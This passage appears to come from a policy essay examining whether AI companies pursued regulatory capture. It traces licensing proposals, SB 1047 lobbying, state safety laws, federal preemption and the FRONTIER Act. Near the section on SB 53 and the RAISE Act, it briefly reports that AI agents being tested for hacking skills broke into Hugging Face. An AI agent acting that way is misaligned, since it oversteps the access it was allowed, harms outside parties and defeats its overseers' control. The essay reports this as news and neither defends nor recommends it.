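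Four days later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified before the subcommittee. In his testimony, which Microsoft published as *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he called the framework's approach to safety strong and backed its licensing regime as a sensible balance between protecting the public and advancing innovation. This was the clearest support that any large AI company gave to a particular licensing proposal in Congress that year. Leach reports that at the same hearing William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified that the "genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone could obtain the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Nvidia sold chips to nearly every developer, so a rule that reduced the number of developers would have left it with fewer customers.

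The framework never became law because it was never turned into a licensing bill. On the day of Altman's testimony, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. Senate leaders focused on private forums on AI that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, ran that autumn. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that emphasised research funding, left detailed rules to the committees and did not propose a licensing agency. After the 2024 elections Republicans controlled both the Senate and the White House, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

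Some of the doubts came from senators. Hirono had said in May that she could not envision a licensing scheme for something so vast. Blumenthal warned that even if Congress created ten new agencies, companies would "run circles around" them unless it also paid for scientific expertise. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most computation-heavy models to go through a federal evaluation programme before release, but Congress has not passed it.

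Microsoft publicly supported the framework in September 2023, which critics can cite if they want credit for defeating it. But the framework never came to a vote, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI visibly campaigned to turn it into a bill. It failed through neglect, which could have happened without any warnings about capture.

### Brussels in 2023 and Washington in 2025

OpenAI's behaviour in Europe suggests that it was more selective about regulation than Altman's testimony implied. Documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission and published in June 2023 show that in 2022 OpenAI urged officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, a category that brought duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The company argued that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although customers might use it in high-risk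 ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the broad high-risk label and gave the makers of such models a shorter set of duties. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to reduce the burden on large providers, so the change cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

While Parliament was still working on that text, a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the Reuters report of the threat as an example of companies resisting oversight.

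The two positions can be consistent. The European rules would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while Altman had told Hirono that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems. A person who worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably want light rules for GPT-3 and heavy ones for its distant successors. This position is also very convenient for a company, because a future licence is a distant and uncertain cost, while the AI Act's costs were certain and near.

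By May 2025 Altman had also dropped his support for future licensing. On 8 May he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz, who asked him how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval would be. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his 2023 testimony and quoted his new call for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". At the 2023 hearing he had also named Chinese competition as a danger of regulation, but had still recommended an agency. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the Trump administration for federal relief from state AI laws, warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

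Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman could reject a heavy-handed approval process without rejecting every kind, but he did not describe a better one. Abiri argues that companies and governments alike have learned to portray any safety rule as helping a foreign rival, which would explain the change in tone. Altman may also have genuinely changed his mind, since OpenAI had by then released several models stronger than GPT-4 without the disasters that some people had feared. Either way, by 2025 OpenAI was not asking for the entry barrier that the critics had predicted.

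### Whether a licence could have worked

Some opponents of licensing had reasons other than suspicion of the companies. In June 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the cost of training a capable model was falling so quickly that governments could not restrict the technology to a few developers without drastic surveillance. They added that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, and that licensing would concentrate the market. If thousands of products then depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to strengthen existing regulators and the defences of whatever attackers were likely to target. They had no AI company to protect, but they doubted the forecasts of catastrophe, so they saw less benefit in licensing.

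Amodei's own figures strengthen the cost argument. He told senators that algorithms become about twice as efficient every year and that chips double in speed every one to two years. If a chip's price stays the same, the cost of building a model of a given ability then falls by a factor of 2.8 (2 × √2) to 4 (2 × 2) each year. Howard estimated that a leading system costs $100 million. After four years, an equally capable model would cost about $1.6 million at the slower rate and about $400,000 at the faster one.

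The compute threshold has the same problem. Four years of better algorithms would cut the necessary computation by a factor of 16, so a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, the new model would not need a licence, although it would be just as dangerous. If the agency lowered the threshold to cover it, small companies and university laboratories would need licences too, which would break Altman's promise to spare them. A threshold based on capability, which he preferred, would lead to the same choice.

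Supporters of licensing could reply that a new danger will normally appear first in the most expensive models, which only a few companies can build. Licensing those models gives society some years to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, before cheap copies arrive. Altman told Durbin that the scarcity of advanced chips, and America's influence over the companies that supply them, made even international standards workable. Marcus compared a licence to the approval of a medicine, where the developer has to show experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. Such a review can keep a bad product from reaching a hundred million people, though it can't stop a criminal from making one at home.

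This reply makes a persuasive case that a licence can buy time, though probably not permanent control, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. Much of the case for a licence therefore depends on whether governments would use the delay. Both arguments also matter for capture, because if the cost of matching last year's models keeps falling, a licence protects an incumbent mainly at the frontier, and only while the agency keeps rivals from selling what they can already build.

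### Which companies asked, and how seriously

OpenAI made the most prominent request for licensing, but only in outline. Altman proposed an agency, a compute or capability threshold, tests and audits, though his written testimony allowed registration as an alternative to licensing. OpenAI published no draft bill. Its request was clear in the spring and summer of 2023, but Altman had reversed his position by May 2025.

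Microsoft was more concrete, specifying what would need a licence and then endorsing a proposal by two senators. It publicly supported licensing from May to at least September 2023. Anthropic asked for something close to a licence without using the word, and Amodei was the most candid about the burden it might place on the industry. In June 2023, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators, advised by an agency like NIST, to a "Department of AI". Meta's chief AI scientist campaigned against licensing altogether.

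The second step of the prediction therefore holds for only part of the industry, and only for a short time. The requests that Andrew Ng and Bill Gurley described were real, and Microsoft's plan for data centres is the sort of rule that Stigler would have expected a cloud company to favour. But the incumbents did not act as a group, and the company that had been most vocal in asking for licensing was also trying to soften the strictest AI law then under discussion.

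## How the AI companies lobbied on California's SB 1047 and later state bills

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework never became a bill, so no company had to support or oppose it. Companies did have to take a position on California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. By September, most of the incumbents and their trade associations had put their positions in writing.

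Three groups outside the legislature co-sponsored Wiener's bill. The Center for AI Safety had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Encode Justice was a youth organisation, and Economic Security Project Action was a progressive non-profit that wanted California to build a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups.

### What developers would have had to do

AGORA's database copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) gives the bill's text after the main amendments. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the duties of a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation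 thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation.

A compute threshold alone would cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, and the dollar condition guards against this. If a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations costs $120 million and the price of computing then halves, the same run costs $60 million and the bill no longer applies to it.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a plan for testing it and preventing "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes committed by a model with little supervision; or other harm of comparable gravity. Harm done with information that an ordinary person could find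 elsewhere did not count. The developer would also have had to publish the plan with sensitive parts removed, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

SB 1047 was not a licensing bill by the strict test, because no official had to approve anything beforehand. The developer decided whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state could dispute the decision in court. Even an early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, went no further than creating a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certificates.

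The bill relied on lawsuits for enforcement. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the attorney general could seek fines for most violations only if they caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could also award damages and order a developer to change or stop its conduct. The supporters pointed out that ordinary injury law already requires everyone to take reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered in a 2 August letter to Wiener that contracts between developers and users limit much of that liability in practice, so the bill would increase it.

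### The problem of altered copies

The shutdown duty alarmed people who work with open-weight models, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. The bill as amended in August applies the duty only to models that the developer controls. Before those amendments, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in Fortune that the provision would devastate the open-source community. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, called her claim false.

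Responsibility for adapted models was a more serious difficulty. The bill protected small companies by placing no duties on a start-up that spent less than $10 million adapting a model such as Meta's Llama. But if a future Llama had been large enough to be covered, Meta alone would have had to take reasonable care that these adapted versions did not enable a critical harm, and to test what adaptation could do. This would have burdened Meta more than OpenAI, which keeps control of its closed models.

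The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) gave the example of a third party who trains a released model on weapons data that the developer never used. It claimed that the developer would be liable for "any potential harm" from the altered model. This was an exaggeration, because the bill excluded harms that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled. But it was unclear how a court would apply that exclusion to a model altered years after its release. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-model organisations Hugging Face and EleutherAI, asked for a more proportionate division of responsibility.

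### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August. The biggest changes came after 23 July, when Anthropic (2024) told a state Assembly committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators accepted a long list of amendments.

Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. It thought officials were likely to be mistaken about what worked in such a young field. It wanted companies to write their own plans, and the state to punish them before any harm occurred only for having no plan, misrepresenting it or creating an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic also wanted the bill to drop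 the Frontier Model Division, narrow the protections for whistleblowers, allow 15 days for incident reports, and no longer require operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. Microsoft had proposed such customer checks in 2023.

Wiener conceded much of this. The August amendments removed the division and the criminal penalty for lying in a certificate, and limited most fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that Wiener believed he had met Anthropic's core concerns. The customer checks and the 72-hour deadline stayed in the bill.

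On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version of SB 1047 was halfway between the original bill and the company's own proposal. Dario Amodei wrote that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

Several of Anthropic's requests affected competition. It asked legislators to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models, and the supporters' summary of the amended bill does not include that section. Uniform prices would probably have helped small buyers, who have less bargaining power, so this request looks like an incumbent protecting its position. But Anthropic also asked that the state be allowed only to raise the compute threshold, which would reduce the number of models covered, and it wanted a threshold for fine-tuning high enough to spare smaller companies. A firm hoping to use the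 bill against newcomers would have wanted lower thresholds.

### Where the other companies stood

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, 15 months after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that frontier models raise national security questions that federal agencies, unlike states, have the expertise to handle. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quoted Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That was nearly right, since Kwon mainly objected to the state, rather than the federal government, regulating frontier models.

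Kwon also listed federal measures that OpenAI supported. He praised Biden's executive order, which required the company to report on its largest models, and endorsed three bills in Congress. The bills would have given legal backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, opened computing resources to researchers and paid for AI education. OpenAI (2024) did not name a bill that would have placed duties on OpenAI. Wiener had heard a similar argument when he wrote California's net neutrality law. He recalled that telecoms companies had told him to leave the matter to Congress while making it impossible for Congress to act.

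Google and Meta had written to legislators earlier in the summer. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A Reuters report republished by ThePrint attributes a similar complaint to Meta. Meta also argued that the bill would discourage the release of open models such as Llama. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's complaint about "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

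Andreessen Horowitz made the capture argument in its letter to Wiener. It wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, which would handicap them "to the benefit of big tech". In the same letter, the firm cited pushback from "nearly every major developer and investor", which would be strange if the bill favored the major developers.

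Some of the firm's other claims were weak too. It cited three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, including GPT-4, as proof that the bill would soon cover many more. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and developers had built those three from scratch. The firm also argued that the $100 million limit was meaningless because many start-ups had raised more than that, but that funding also has to pay for salaries and for more than one model. Its complaint that small companies could come under the bill by altering a covered model was stronger, and the amendment exempting fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million addressed much of it.

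Smaller companies were also divided. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter from more than 130 founders claiming that the bill could send developers to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this false. The bill's criminal penalty at the time was for perjury, which requires a wilful lie. The founders also feared that the bill would "undermine competition", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Imbue, a small developer that thought the bill might cover its future models, backed it. It wrote in a letter, quoted on the campaign site *Support for SB 1047*, that developers could adopt robust safety practices "while remaining competitive".

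The trade associations all opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's request for a veto had 14 signatories, including the National Venture Capital Association and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). NetChoice (2024), in a joint letter with Chamber of Progress, another technology lobby, called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". Yet a year earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

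The main positions were as follows.

| Company or group | Date in 2024 | Position | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 August | Opposed | Frontier models are a federal matter because of national security |
| Google | Summer | Opposed | California would become a bad place to develop AI |
| Meta | June | Opposed | No standards exist to comply with, and open models would suffer |
| Microsoft | Summer | Opposed, according to The Markup | The Markup mentions its letter without quoting it |
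| Anthropic, before amendment | 23 July | Would support if amended | The state should punish failures after harm and leave the content of plans to companies |
| Anthropic, after amendment | 21 August | Cautiously favourable | Safety plans become compulsory at a bearable cost |
| xAI and its founder, Elon Musk | August | Supported | Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | Opposed | Compliance costs favour large companies and closed models |
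| California Chamber of Commerce and 13 other associations | 6 September | Asked for a veto | Liability for other people's misuse, and harm to start-ups and open models |

The capture theory puts incumbents and start-up investors on opposite sides, but on SB 1047 Andreessen Horowitz stood with OpenAI, Google and Meta.

### The veto

The state Senate approved the original bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15, and the Senate passed it 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

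Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, doubted that anyone really held this opinion. Opponents had demanded assurances that the bill would not reach small companies, and supporters had gladly given them. But trade associations had already made the same argument to Newsom. Three weeks before the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce told him that a bill based on model size was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because cheaper models could also do critical harm. The associations did not want California to regulate small models either.

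Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, to lobby against SB 1047, and that the investor Ron Conway, who owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, worked hard to defeat it. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, according to Alexander. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom asking for a veto. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written separately to Wiener, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published her letter, calling it a rare intervention in state legislation. OpenAI then cited both letters.

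These accounts come from people who wanted the bill to pass, and Alexander relied partly on anonymous sources in the campaign. They describe a plausible motive for Newsom's veto but don't show that lobbying changed his mind. He had warned in May, before most of the letters, that California could put itself in a perilous position if it were to "over regulate" and "chase a shiny object". Voters seem to have wanted the bill. In a poll whose neutral wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62 percent to 25. Weak-rule capture is a reasonable suspicion, but under Wei and colleagues' definition, a critic would also have to show that the lobbying caused the veto and that the bill would have served the public.

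### Did the fight refute the capture theory?

Alexander wrote that many opponents had called SB 1047 a Trojan horse for the big AI companies, but that three of the biggest then proved them "exactly wrong" by opposing it. He complained that none of these critics admitted the mistake. He also thought the fight might make socialists more willing to treat people worried about AI catastrophe, whom they had accused of being industry stooges, as potential allies.

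His argument is strong against the claim that incumbents were behind the bill, but weaker as evidence of what the bill would have done. American airline regulation raised fares without making the airlines consistently rich, and a company can oppose a rule that hurts its smaller rivals more. Andreessen Horowitz's letter was mostly about this possible harm to smaller companies. The exemptions in SB 1047 make that harm unlikely, because a newcomer would have had no compliance costs as a developer unless it was spending $100 million on computing for one model or $10 million on adapting a covered one.

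The journalist Garrison Lovely offered a different explanation in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete, during the August amendments. He wrote that a licensing system could give established companies an advantage, "but no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". If he is right, the companies' opposition to SB 1047 does not show that they would have opposed licensing.

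Big AI companies have more to fear from liability than small ones do, while a licence fee is a heavier burden on small companies. A company can estimate the cost of a licence in advance, and a large company hardly notices it. Liability grows with the damage and with the defendant's ability to pay. Suppose a model contributes to a disaster costing $1 billion, and a court makes its developer pay. A start-up with $50 million in assets would lose $50 million and close, while Google would have to pay the whole billion.

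Microsoft's behaviour fits this explanation. In 2023 it endorsed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, singling out its licensing regime, and in 2024 it joined the opposition to a bill that imposed considerable liability but required no licence. Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit, because it asked California to rely less on supervision before a disaster and more on liability afterwards, and was willing to share responsibility even when someone else had misused its model. OpenAI's letter doesn't mention liability, so Lovely's account of the company's motives is an inference.

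Defenders of the capture theory can also argue that the incumbents were split and that capture needs only one company. Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind SB 1047 would have required, and it told Newsom that some competitors had not adopted one. Requiring rivals to adopt what a company already has is a familiar way to raise their costs. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, also advised Musk's xAI. Critics accused him of a conflict of interest because he held shares in another AI company, and he then gave the shares away.

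This reply could be right, but the evidence for it is poor. OpenAI and Google had published similar safety plans, so they would have had the same advantage as Anthropic, but they opposed the bill. Anthropic's amendments made compliance cheaper for everyone, including the competitors it supposedly wanted to burden, and its support was late and half-hearted. xAI was barely a year old and trying to catch up, so it was unlikely to be protecting a lead. And if one lukewarm supporter counts as evidence for the theory, while opposition from most of the industry doesn't count against it, almost any bill would confirm the theory.

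### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a transparency bill without SB 1047's liability provisions. The Senate passed it 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Later amendments reserved the full duties for large developers and required a lighter transparency report from those making less than $500 million.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Its endorsement had none of the reservations in its 2024 letter. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After the bill became law, OpenAI and Meta spoke favorably of it.

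The pattern was similar in New York, where in June 2025 the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, another law on safety plans and incident reports. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz called it "stupid". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's and signed it in December. OpenAI and Anthropic then said they supported the act, while asking for a federal law.

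The companies' resistance softened after legislators removed the liability provisions, roughly as Lovely's explanation predicts. This also fits weak-rule capture, because the companies came to accept laws that required little beyond what several of them already did voluntarily. Neither explanation supports the 2023 prediction. Anthropic, the company most willing to support state laws, publicly worried about their effect on small firms, and no incumbent asked California or New York to require licences.

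OpenAI's position changed again after July 2026, when AI agents it was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. On 9 September the company called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Kwon had also wanted federal regulation in 2024, but he used it as a reason to reject a binding state law. In 2025 Altman told Cruz that European-style prior approval would be disastrous. Senator Hawley opened an investigation into the breach in the same week as OpenAI's announcement. The company may have learned from the breach, or it may have preferred to help write a law that now looked likely.

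## The campaign to override state AI laws

OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a federal law while accepting New York's RAISE Act. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. A federal agency can override state law only with powers Congress has given it, and a president cannot do so by order alone. Anyone who wanted relief from California's or New York's rules therefore needed an act of Congress or a court ruling striking them down. Congress had passed no AI safety law that could replace them.

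### OpenAI's request and the ten-year moratorium

On 13 March 2025 Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the company's proposals for a national AI plan to the White House science office (OpenAI, 2025). Companies that voluntarily worked with the federal AI Safety Institute would receive "pre-emption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security", according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reported that the relief would cover companies "big and small". Lehane argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws, according to Fortune (2025).

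OpenAI offered to give government officials access to its models. But it could have stopped cooperating at any time, and at worst it would have lost its protection from state rules. Seven months earlier, Jason Kwon had told Scott Wiener that frontier models were a matter for federal agencies. OpenAI was now proposing to lift the state rules without any binding federal rule to replace them. The proposal would also have done little for small companies, because few of them train frontier models.

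Google asked for preemption too, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. The White House received more than 8,700 submissions, and Just Security lists preemption as a common theme. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills then under consideration in state legislatures.

That spring House Republicans put a much broader measure into the budget package that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The measure would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years and contained no federal safety rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

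The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate the opposition to preemption in principle, because Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise with a Republican colleague collapsed. Still, the vote shows that a Republican Senate would not pass this version. The incumbents were also divided. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly argued that a ten-year ban was too blunt while Congress had no plan of its own. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

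### Executive Order 14365 and the White House framework

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which gave the attorney general 30 days to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies would consider withholding other grants unless states promised not to enforce their AI laws.

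The order also directed two regulators to look for ways their existing powers could override state laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require a model to alter truthful answers.

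Trump justified the order partly by arguing that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He also complained of ideological bias, citing Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The order imposed no safety requirements on developers. It directed officials to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but those exceptions did not limit which laws the task force could challenge in court.

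Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 other jurisdictions and the District of Columbia separately resisted federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The outlet described the administration's push as stalled in the courts by June 2026.

The White House released its bill proposal on 20 March 2026 as a four-page framework. Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) counts 27 recommendations, prepared by the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the venture capitalist David Sacks, and says that existing agencies would handle oversight. eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* quotes the main request, that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". The White House's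 *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also proposed grants, tax incentives and technical help for small businesses. It called for national security agencies to have enough expertise to understand frontier models, partly by consulting the companies that make them.

The moratorium, the order and the framework would all have removed state rules and put little or nothing in their place, which is consistent with weak-rule capture. Whether it was capture also depends on who caused it. OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption before the administration pursued it. But Trump had his own reasons, including competition with China and a dislike of anti-discrimination rules, and might have acted without the companies' requests. *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, a commentary from the R Street Institute think tank, defends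 a single standard on economic and geopolitical grounds.

### The Great American AI Act

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had previously mostly dismissed AI's security risks and tried to preempt state safety laws, and that its tone changed markedly after the announcement. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

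Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. States could not regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Both the audits and the preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

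The sponsors' description of the draft caused some confusion. Trahan's office wrote that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill does not distinguish federalizing from preempting. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) read the language as able to preempt all three, which fits the sponsors' explanation better. Trahan's office also named a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

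Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing with its preemption clause as written. Trahan's office responded to such criticism by saying that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. States still could not set stricter ones, which was Carson's objection.

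### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills so that each could go to the right committee. They put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. It sorts them by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

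| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly independent audit, and register |
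| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator, with a report at least every six months |

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A new laboratory that had spent $3 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill applies to a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone, which is largely consistent with the bill's text.

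The bill would require a large developer to register and pay a fee before training or releasing a frontier model, but it is not a licensing law by the strict test, because officials could not refuse a registration. It licenses evaluators rather than developers. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. This power is the closest the bill comes to what the critics of 2023 feared, but an official would have to find a danger before using it, whereas a licensing agency can simply withhold approval.

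The preemption clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for children, and control of their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

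The revised clause is narrower than the June draft. California's training-data law, for example, would probably survive, because the disclosures it requires are not mainly about catastrophe. Nat Purser, who had criticised the draft, welcomed the change in a comment published by Capitol Releases. But the sponsors had also dropped the three-year limit, so the clause would last until Congress repealed it.

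The clause also leaves a gap because it defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. The developer of a specialised biology model trained with 10^25 operations that could help someone make a pathogen would have no duties under the federal bill, and no state could require an audit of that risk. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because small, specialised models might be dangerous too. Under the FRONTIER Act, California could not even make their safety testing public.

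The gap would tend to grow because officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improved, increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold, where neither level of government could require disclosure.

### The money

OpenAI and Anthropic quickly increased their spending on federal lobbying, according to their disclosure filings. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which lobbied on many more issues, including social media, privacy and tax, spent about $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. The companies' filings list the issues lobbyists raised but not the amount spent on each, so it is unclear how much went to preemption.

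Election money is a better guide to what donors wanted, because some committees formed around this dispute. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support one national framework over separate state laws. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and, as an individual, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2023 Marc Andreessen had warned that AI executives would use regulation to build a cartel against the start-ups he funds, but by 2025 his firm and one of those executives were backing the same campaign against state regulation.

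Meta set up its own committees for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that Carson had helped to found and that supports AI safeguards. These commitments were far larger than what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on lobbying in a year. The incumbents were also spending against each other, which makes it hard to describe this as one industry buying one policy.

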